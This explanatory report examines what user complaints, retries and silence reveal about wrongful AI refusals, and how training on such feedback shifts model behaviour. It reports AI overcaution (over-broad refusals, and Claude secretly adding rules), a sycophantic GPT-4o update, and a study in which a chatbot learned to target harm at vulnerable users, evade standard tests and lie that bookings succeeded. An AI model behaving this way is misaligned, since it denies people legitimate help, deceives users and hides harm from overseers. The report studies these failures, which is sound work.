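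Praise is no more reliable as a guide to whether a model should have refused. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that users tended to praise a model when it had gone along with an improper request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many users were testing models, they often did so to encourage the model to continue. A developer who took such praise as a sign that the model had responded correctly would count some harmful answers as successes.

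Software that reads messages also cannot detect a reaction in the 86% of refused conversations where the user sends no further message, however accurate the software is.

### People and products missing from these logs

The conversations in the 13 samples date from April 2023 to July 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones in them. The conversations also predate OpenAI's move to safe completions, so they contain few of the careful partial answers that many users now receive.

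Kireyev checked the refusal labels in these logs with a second classifier, which agreed with the first on 89% of responses overall. For GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, however, the second classifier counted 82% of the responses labeled as refusals as answers, perhaps because that model often declined part of a request and helped with the rest. The labels also include refusals for lack of ability, so the mix of user reactions doesn't describe safety refusals alone.

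WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M attract enthusiasts and people who test models, and Kireyev warns against assuming the effects would be the same size in consumer products. All the conversations analysed are in English. A hospital pharmacist using an assistant at work would probably try fewer workarounds than these users, and might have a colleague to ask instead of retrying.

The logs cannot show whether anyone left a product for good. Kireyev cites research on a banking chatbot in which a single failure came before about 45% of long-term departures. That doesn't mean 45% of failures lead to a departure, since most customers may meet a failure and stay. Some of those who left may also have been about to leave anyway. To measure whether refusals drive users away, a company would need to follow accounts over time and compare users who met a refusal with users who were equally likely to meet one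 but didn't.

Above all, the logs contain no expert verdict on which refusals were wrongful. The 7% who retried and the 1% who complained therefore include users reacting to both wrongful and justified refusals, while the mixture equation requires a separate rate for each. A company could estimate these rates by auditing a random sample of refusals and then applying Kireyev's method to each group. This would take a lot of data. Even with 5,943 refusals by GPT-4-Turbo, the margin of error was about 6 points either way, so a modest difference between wrongful and justified refusals could easily go unnoticed.

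## Interviews, surveys and public protest: what refused users say

Researchers can see from a log that someone stopped replying after a refusal, but not whether that person felt ashamed or gave up looking for help. To learn that, researchers have to ask users or read what users say in public.

### Refusals in mental-health conversations

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals by AI assistants that people use for emotional support. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 users and 21 mental-health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They defined refusal broadly, to include responses that merely steered the conversation to another subject, and divided the experience of being refused into five stages.

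| Stage | What users described | What professionals said |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations beforehand | Some had come to see ChatGPT as a friend | Nobody has settled what an AI's role towards its users should be |
| The trigger | The assistant took a harmless remark for a risk | A clinician would ask questions before deciding |
| The wording | A warm voice suddenly turned impersonal, and some felt blamed | Someone already hopeless may conclude that even the AI won't help |
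| The referral | Advice to see a doctor or call a crisis line could be patronising or impractical | Referral is usually right, because an AI's response in a crisis is too unpredictable |
| The aftermath | Some accepted the refusal and others tried a different assistant | A therapist can repair broken trust, but a chatbot may not be able to |

Several users felt the assistant had misread them. An older man remarked that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. The assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor, which left him feeling unsupported and watched. A woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when ChatGPT told her it could not break curses for her.

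Both refusals look wrongful as the users describe them. But the study relied on users' own descriptions, even when professionals assessed a case, so it did not audit what the assistant had seen.

The professionals sometimes thought that a limit was reasonable but badly handled. One therapist could understand why the assistant would decline to tell a user where to find methamphetamine, but she would have asked why the user wanted it. The user might want it for a landlord who accepts it instead of rent. In another case, an assistant turned down a user who wanted a romantic partner, and a trainee psychologist suggested that it should have acknowledged the user's feelings. An auditor could call both refusals justified even if the way the assistant delivered them left the users worse off.

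People's opinions of a refusal can also change. One man became angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a problem and told him to seek help, but he later said that it "did the right thing". He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which made the advice easier to follow. If he had rated the response only at the time, the company would not have learned that he changed his mind.

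The survey results fit his experience. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), participants rated the long-term effects of refusals at 4.07 on average and the short-term effects at 3.49. However, they were guessing at the effects of refusals in written scenarios, which the researchers had based mostly on negative stories from the news and Reddit.

Interviews can also complicate the results of rating experiments, in which people preferred vague answers to blunt refusals. One long-time user told Tang and colleagues that she preferred blunt refusals because gentle redirections were harder to recognise and, she felt, spoiled the voice she relied on for support. Someone rating a single response is unlikely to notice this.

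Some users don't realise they have been refused. When the researchers searched for cases online, they found people often writing that an assistant had "stopped working". A company that sorts complaints by keyword could file these as technical faults.

The most serious harm may be the hardest to detect. Many of the users had turned to AI because they distrusted professional care or could not get it, so an assistant that sends them back to it may leave them with nowhere to go. One man came to accept that the AI's response was meant to be safe, but he still felt that nobody could help him. If someone in his position stops looking for help, the company can see only that the conversation ended.

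Six interviews are enough to establish that a refusal can cause shame, but the study cannot show how common such harms are. Thirteen of the 32 users had been refused while seeking support, but the users were all volunteers, and people with a memorable refusal may have been more likely to take part.

### The protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users protested on the social network X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. They came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described a more practical dependence, such as work routines built around it.

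Lai explains the protest with Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Many users saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so they could not take it to a competitor and could only complain. One wrote that a companion called Rui would not be Rui without the model. Lai found relatively few posts about moving elsewhere, but people who had moved had less reason to post under a hashtag that called for the model's return, so we can't tell from the posts how many left.

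The way OpenAI made the change seems to have mattered too. Of the 31 posts that used coercive terms such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) also appealed to users' rights or demanded a say, compared with about 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that a company may provoke more protest by making a change abruptly than by making the same change after a warning.

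None of Lai's ten categories covers safety restrictions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) comes closer to covering them. It examines 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu used a language model to classify the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to interpret. In 7.9% of them, the main theme was an intervention such as model switching, a safety mechanism or a change of settings.

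About 10% of the posts, or 5,746, called on OpenAI to stop or reverse such interventions. Demands that the company explain itself and take responsibility (12,748) and that it keep GPT-4o available (11,613) each drew more than twice as many posts. These figures only roughly indicate how much of the protest concerned safety, because the categories also include other changes and Wu had not yet tested how reliably the model assigned them. Still, a developer would usually be wrong to read a #Keep4o post as a complaint about overcaution.

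The protest grew again after OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but the company went ahead in February.

Many protesters said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each. An automated judge scored the 2,100 responses. All three models averaged between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10 for empathy, and the differences were not statistically significant.

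Other scores did change, with the average for recognising a crisis rising from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. In a conversation about self-harm by a minor, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. The score for safety of advice fell from 9.70 for GPT-4o to 9.28 for GPT-5-mini, which was more likely to give advice that the scoring rules reserve for professionals.

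Keeman and Keeman used their own scoring tool and did not test the full version of GPT-5, so protesters may have noticed a difference that the experiment missed. But if the scores are right, the model the protesters wanted back was more likely to overlook someone in danger. The newer model was also less cautious with advice, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that OpenAI made its models too careful.

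### When Replika removed erotic role-play

Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion, suddenly removed erotic role-play in 2023. Researchers could therefore observe users' reactions to a restriction that began at a known time. Lai describes a case study in which users saw the change as the death of their companion and expressed grief and a sense of betrayal. A Harvard Business School study of Replika users, which Keeman and Keeman summarise, also found feelings of loss and betrayal after an update changed how the companion behaved. About 37% of the users in that study described their Replika as a partner.

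The timing makes it likely that the update caused these reactions. Their strength shows how much some users had lost, but it does not show that Replika should have kept the feature. Suppose another companion app had refused erotic role-play from the start. After the update, both apps would refuse the same requests, but only Replika's users would have lost something they were used to. A developer who judged the apps by the number of protests would wrongly conclude that Replika was far more overcautious.

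Users' grief after a sudden change can still be a reason to give notice or phase the change in. But that reason concerns how to introduce a restriction, and it could apply whether the restriction is good or bad.

### Complaints about Claude in 2026

Anthropic's users had good grounds to complain about blocked requests in the summer of 2026, because the company was knowingly blocking harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that were probably benign, and gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. A classifier the company added at the end of June flagged even more harmless coding work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), also from Anthropic, says the company intentionally blocked almost all biology questions at launch because waiting for a more precise filter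 would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

These safeguards also affected outside tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%. A drop of that size supports the complaint that the safeguards affected ordinary scientific questions, although exam questions are not a sample of what users ask.

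People who complained that Anthropic was blocking harmless requests were therefore right. It is harder to say whether the margin was too wide, because that depends on how much serious harm it prevented, which users could not see. Before narrowing the biology filter in August, Anthropic rewrote its rules with advice from internal and external experts and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests. The company had been working on a narrower filter since launch, so the change doesn't prove that complaints persuaded it. In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

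Other critics objected to refusals by Claude. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes asking Claude Sonnet 5 to help with a story in which aliens present writings that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused, even after Grush explained that it was fiction. When Grush entered the same prompts in a new conversation, Claude went along with the story. The refusal looks like a mistake, and the different result in the new conversation is at least weak evidence of that, although Grush, who made the complaint, also ran the test.

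Grush suspected that Anthropic had tightened its models to satisfy the US government, which had imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June. Grush may have been right that Sonnet 5 had no need to refuse a story about religion, but the new classifier Anthropic described would not explain the refusal, because that classifier was for cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.

Grush's article also included a reader poll with 168 votes. Of those voting, 36% said Claude had become far too preachy, 14% said they had run into a problem once or twice, and 39% said they had had no problems. People who open an article about Claude getting worse are not typical users, so the poll can't show how common the problem was.

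### Restrictions that users cannot see

Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, describes a different kind of complaint. Fable 5 launched in June with safeguards that made it less effective at some AI research tasks without users' knowledge. People found out from the system card and were furious. Anthropic apologised and said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The company admitted a mistake, as it would in a successful appeal, but the mistake was a bad policy rather than errors in particular cases.

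In November, users again accused Claude of sabotaging their work. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use, though it had limited some research skills when training Fable 5.2. He said some reports looked like "overcaution", meaning that Claude had become too attached to rules it had set itself during a long task. Some users were also sharing screenshots of the old Fable 5 system card, so the hidden safeguards in June may have made ordinary failures in November look deliberate.

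The head of a dating company complained that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' preferences about skin tone and had undermined a system for estimating IQ. Other users were uneasy about the product itself. Even if Claude had good reason not to build these features, it should have said so openly. A single count of complaints would not separate objections to the refusal from objections to the secrecy. Pearl attributes the account of what Claude did to the company head and mentions no independent check of the disputed work.

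### Complaints about Gemini's filters

Google's users have made similar complaints on its developer forum. In one thread, *Full responses now get erased instead of stopping generation*, a writer asked Google to undo changes it made to its safety filters around 11 March 2026. The writer praised Gemini's style but said the filters were stifling creative work. A post like this shows that someone noticed a change, but readers can't judge whether the filter was right without seeing the erased text.

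In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, a complaint from July, a paying subscriber listed prompts that Google's image generator had accepted and rejected. It would make a portrait of a smiling woman, but not of a smiling woman holding a notebook. It also rejected prompts for a farmer in a wheat field and a businesswoman in a modern office, with a warning that the images might violate Google's policies. The complaint is useful because the rejected prompts look harmless and anyone with access to the product could try them, but it doesn't show how many users had the same problem.

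In July a Google executive invited users on X to say what the Gemini app still did badly. According to Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026), users mainly asked for more reliable links with Google's office software, better use of tools and better ways to organise chats. Google said many fixes were coming but its restrictions on celebrity likenesses would stay. Refusals may not be people's main concern when they can complain about anything.

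### Checking the requests that a change affected

A protest can show a company that users noticed a change and what some of them lost. To find out whether the new rules are better, the company needs experts to examine the requests that the old and new versions treat differently.

Suppose a writing assistant starts refusing 50 kinds of romantic scene that it used to write, and thousands of users protest. If experts apply the company's policy and find that 45 of the 50 are acceptable, the change has mostly created wrongful refusals. If they find that only 5 are acceptable, it has mostly stopped harmful answers. Users have lost the same 50 kinds of scene either way and may protest just as loudly.

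The experts should also examine requests that the old version refused and the new one answers. Users seldom organise against getting what they asked for, so complaints that rules are too loose tend to come from other people, often only after someone has been hurt. Keeman and Keeman give the example of Character.ai, a companion chatbot service that banned users under 18 in October 2025 after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides.

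## Training experiments: what happens when models learn from user reactions

Developers can also train a reward model on users' reactions and use its scores to train a chat model. *WildReward* trained a reward model on the messages that WildChat users sent after a response. The paper found that a few hundred angry replies to correct refusals could cause the reward model to give low scores to all refusals.

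### Learning from the next message

In most follow-up messages, users don't evaluate the previous response. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to classify a sample of 10,000 user messages. It labelled about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

For the training data, gpt-oss-120b sorted user messages into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. The researchers dropped the neutral level, except for about 12,000 messages that closely resembled a nearby message with positive feedback. This left about 186,000 responses, each labeled by how well the user received it. Some labels partly reflect gpt-oss-120b's own assessment of the response, because its instructions let it consider response quality when the user's message was unclear.

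To deal with users' objections to justified refusals, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b check the negative cases and corrected about 572 labels. These were only 0.3% of the data, but leaving them uncorrected changed the reward model drastically.

Each pair in the test contained a refusal and an answer to the same prompt. The reward model should score the refusal higher when the prompt is sensitive and the answer higher when it is acceptable. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter version ranked the pairs correctly.

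| Training data | Sensitive prompts (refusal is correct) | Acceptable prompts (answer is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| With the 572 corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Both changes have the same cause. People rarely thank a model for refusing, so without the corrections, most refusals in the training data were probably labeled as bad. The reward model learned to give refusals low scores, which is right for acceptable prompts but wrong for harmful ones. A program that always preferred answering to refusing would get 100% on the acceptable prompts and 0% on the sensitive ones.

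With the corrections, the reward model preferred a refusal for 28% of acceptable prompts, compared with 3% without them, so a chat model trained on its scores could become overcautious. But the corrections also helped the reward model better distinguish sensitive prompts from acceptable ones. The odds of preferring the refusal were about 24 times as high for sensitive prompts as for acceptable ones with the corrections, compared with 13 times without them.

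When the researchers kept the corrections but left out the 12,000 extra positive examples, accuracy on sensitive prompts fell to 68.3%, even though they had not chosen those examples for their relevance to refusals.

### Another model's idea of harm

The 572 corrections depend on what gpt-oss-120b classifies as harmful. Under its instructions, a refusal counted as correct if the request was harmful or sensitive, with violence, self-harm and sexual content among the examples. It received the request and the response, but not the earlier conversation. If a model had refused to answer a question about sexual health or to help a novelist with a fight scene, gpt-oss-120b might have labeled the refusal correct and overruled the user's justified complaint.

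It may also share blind spots with the models it was checking, since WildChat's conversations were with other OpenAI models. Human experts could have read all 572 cases in a few days and determined how many of the corrections were right.

The researchers then trained a chat model using the reward model's scores. The chat model improved on tests of mathematics, instruction following and creative writing, but none of these tests measured whether it refused the right requests.

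### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's AI chatbot would praise a response with a heart. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of responses, and the researchers counted all the others as negative examples.

This reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. The researchers tried removing such cases with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped. They left the data mostly unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward model to counteract the problem.

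They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but each used a different weight for predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
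| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues consider safety largely maintained, but they found that the goals of safety and hearts tended to conflict. They did not report how often each version refused, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from answering requests the models should have refused.

People often put a heart on a friendly farewell, and the third version learned to say goodbye in the middle of conversations. The 28% increase in hearts means about 13 per 10,000 responses instead of 10. The training changed the chatbot's tone for everyone, although very few people give hearts.

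### Training on retries

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, treated a retry as a request for a better response. They classified 26.5% of user messages in WildChat as retries that included feedback, such as a correction or clarification. In these cases they had a model rewrite the earlier response using the feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original.

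This makes sense when someone asks for more detail in an essay. But if the original response was a justified refusal and the user's next message tried to get around it, the rewrite could be the harmful answer. Jin and colleagues recognised that some feedback is harmful, so they discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original and filtered the rest for quality.

With filtering, training improved results by 23.4 percentage points on tests based on users' own conversations and 17.7 points on standard tests, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. However, these tests measured how well responses suited the user and followed instructions, so they don't show whether the filter preserved justified refusals. If the reward model used for filtering gave refusals low scores, as the uncorrected one in *WildReward* did, the filter could let harmful rewrites through.

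### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, we can't tell how much of the problem came from the click-based reward.

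Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future launches even when user metrics looked good.

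The episode did not directly concern refusals, but a refusal disappoints a user much as an unwelcome truth does, so a model that learns to avoid thumbs-down clicks may learn to avoid both. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other things, when it realised in the days after the release that something was wrong. Feedback can therefore help reveal a problem even when it is a poor target for training.

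OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might reduce flattery that users soon tire of, but it would not solve the problem of justified refusals, because someone who wants help with fraud may stay dissatisfied with a refusal for as long as they use the product.

### Learning which users reward harm

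Average ratings can look fine even when a model treats a few people very badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all the test situations.

The researchers let the chatbot talk to the simulated users, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, trained the chatbot on the ratings, and repeated the process. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use, violence or theft. When all the users gave a thumbs-up for encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them to act on these temptations, and sometimes told them how.

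The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the highest total rating because it pleased the 2% without losing the approval of the rest.

A developer who checked a random sample of this chatbot's conversations would mostly see good advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also found no difference from the original model when 2% of users rewarded harm. A model could therefore keep declining dangerous requests in tests while learning to grant them to the people most likely to reward it.

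The result depends on how the researchers simulated the users. They instructed the simulated users to approve of harmful responses, and acknowledged that the feedback was not realistic in every setting. But harmful behaviour also increased in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, after similar training, and 2% of a real product's users is a large number of people.

### Training a model to keep people talking

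A developer could reward a model for keeping users engaged instead of pleasing them. In Kireyev's logs, refusals often made people less likely to send another message, so this reward would discourage both justified and unjustified refusals.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used BlenderBot, an early chatbot from Meta, to test a simple way of learning from user reactions. They generated 20 possible responses at each point and used a classifier trained on real conversations to pick one. The classifier predicted either whether the user would reply or whether the user would send a joyful reply of at least five words.

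| How the response was chosen | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Most likely to get any reply | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Most likely to get a joyful reply | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing responses that were likely to get any reply made the chatbot more provocative, and human judges did not prefer those responses to the original chatbot's. They did prefer responses chosen because they were likely to get a joyful reply. But Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice. Users are unlikely to reply joyfully to a refusal, so this signal would probably discourage refusals too.

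Developers have since used engagement to guide work on much larger products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both the number of people using the characters and how much they used them. Over the project, false refusals in user conversations fell from more than 20% to less than 5%.

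The main reward in this training came from trained annotators, who compared responses and also marked false refusals, rather than simply from whether people kept talking. Annotators are a better source of labels than users' reactions because they can judge whether a refusal was necessary. However, the 12 measures the researchers tracked across versions covered refusals, formatting, tone and quality, but not harmful answers. The fall in false refusals could therefore reflect better judgement, a general reluctance to refuse, or both.

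Nie and colleagues also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They used the predictions as an extra score when choosing examples for the model to imitate. They decided against using them as direct rewards, partly because people tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

Whether users come back after a week or more is even harder to train on, because so many other things affect it. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week later, and those who gave more thumbs-down were less likely, but this is only a correlation. They warn that long-term outcomes like retention are much harder to predict from individual responses than hearts are.

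### How departures distort the next round of training

Each time a developer retrains a model on recent conversations, people who have left are missing from the data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out how this can make a model steadily worse for some of its users. For each group of users, they assume that

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users.

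As the model makes more errors for a group of users, a smaller share of that group stays. The developer retrains the model to minimise the average error across everyone who remains, so a group that shrinks has less influence on the next model. That model may then serve the group worse, and more of its members leave.

This can happen even if both groups start out equal. Suppose a model has to choose one number for everyone, and half the users want −1 while the other half want +1. Each user's error is the squared distance between the model's number and the one they want, and a share *e*<sup>−error</sup> of each group stays. The same number of new users joins each group. Choosing 0 minimizes the average error. Everyone then has an error of 1, and 37% of each group stays.

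But this balance is unstable. If one group is 1% larger than usual and the other 1% smaller, the best average choice moves to 0.01. That suits the larger group slightly better, so more of its members stay, and by the next round the imbalance has grown to about 1.1%. It keeps growing until the model serves only one group. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues with a different task and two groups of 1,000, one group had almost disappeared from the data after 500 rounds.

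Another problem with refusals is that the users who stay may be the people the policy is meant to stop. Suppose a product has 1,000 users who keep getting wrongful refusals. Each month, 5% of those remaining complain and 30% leave. Another 200 users keep seeking harmful content and get justified refusals. They all stay, and 40% of them complain each month. Nobody new joins, and the refusal policy doesn't change.

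| Months passed | Wrongly refused users left | Their complaints | Complaints about justified refusals | All complaints | Wrongly refused users' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 130 | 38% |
| 1 | 700 | 35 | 80 | 115 | 30% |
| 2 | 490 | about 25 | 80 | about 105 | 23% |
| 3 | 343 | about 17 | 80 | about 97 | 18% |

Complaints have fallen by a quarter because 657 people with acceptable requests have left, though a manager might think the model has improved. If the developer now trains the model to avoid responses like those that drew complaints, 82% of the training examples will be justified refusals, up from 62% at the start.

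Even an audit could mislead the manager. If every user receives the same number of refusals, the wrongful share of refusals drops from 83% to 63%, only because so many wrongly refused users have left. The developer could avoid this mistake by testing each new model on requests saved from the first month, including requests from users who later left.

New users can hide the losses completely. If 300 people with the same problem joined each month, they would replace those who left, and complaints would stay at 130 a month while the product kept driving people away.

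### Which way each signal pushes

The table shows what a model would probably learn if a developer trained it on one kind of reaction without checking which refusals were justified.

| Reaction and how training uses it | Justified refusals | Wrongful refusals | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints lower a response's score | Fewer | Fewer, mainly for users who complain | More flattery and agreement |
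| Retries lower the score of the response before them | Fewer, since workaround attempts count too | Fewer, mainly for persistent users | Refusals that sound more final |
| Retention raises a response's score | Fewer | Fewer, mainly for users who haven't left | More provocation or flattery |
| Silence read as consent raises a response's score | Stay | Stay, even if they drive people away | More responses that end the conversation |

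The uncorrected reward model in *WildReward* is good evidence for the prediction about complaints, and the BlenderBot experiment shows how rewarding user replies can encourage provocation. The predictions about retries and silence rest mainly on reasoning, because none of these experiments separately measured how retries or silence affect refusals.

The same user reactions can have opposite effects on training, depending on how the developer treats silence. In Kireyev's logs, users sent no further message after 86% of refusals, and retried, tried a workaround or complained after about 10%. If silence counts as approval, refusals get more than eight good labels for every bad one, and the model learns to keep refusing. If the developer ignores silence, nearly all the remaining labels are bad, and the model learns to stop refusing.

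### Safeguards

Williams and colleagues tried adding standard safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But its scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour but did not reliably prevent it. In one setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Training on user ratings without the filter taught it to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it no longer lied about the booking but tried to talk users out of the trip. The filter removes only what the second model flags as harmful, so the chatbot can still learn from borderline cases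 that get through. A similar filter for refusals might block obviously dangerous answers and miss subtler ones.

Another safeguard is to limit how far one round of training can go. The twelfth version of Meta's character model beat the previous version 70.7% of the time when scored by a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time when scored by one trained on internal conversations. In the live test, people who used the characters did so slightly less. Nie and colleagues then capped such win rates at 65% and watched for disagreement between the two reward models. The next three versions increased engagement again. These checks helped stop the model from exploiting flaws in its reward, but they would not help if both reward models undervalued justified refusals.

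Drawing feedback from more people may reduce the influence of a few persistent users. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 users than with the same amount of data from 10, and *WildReward* found a similar benefit. Neither study tested whether using feedback from more people improved decisions about refusals. In the invented example, limiting each person to one complaint would change nothing, because the 80 complaints about justified refusals come from 80 different people.

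Hashimoto and colleagues proposed giving more weight to cases where a model does worst, instead of minimising the average error. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, protects small groups without requiring the developer to know who belongs to them. In an experiment with paid participants using an autocomplete tool, it raised satisfaction among minority users and made gaps between groups less likely to grow.

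With refusals, this method could backfire if the developer measured error by dissatisfaction. In the invented example, people seeking harmful content complain eight times as often as wrongly refused users, so they would seem to be the worst served and would get the most weight. To avoid this, the developer would have to measure error with an audit that covers both answers and refusals. The method could then give extra weight to wrongly refused users who rarely complain, as long as the developer collected enough of their cases before those users left.
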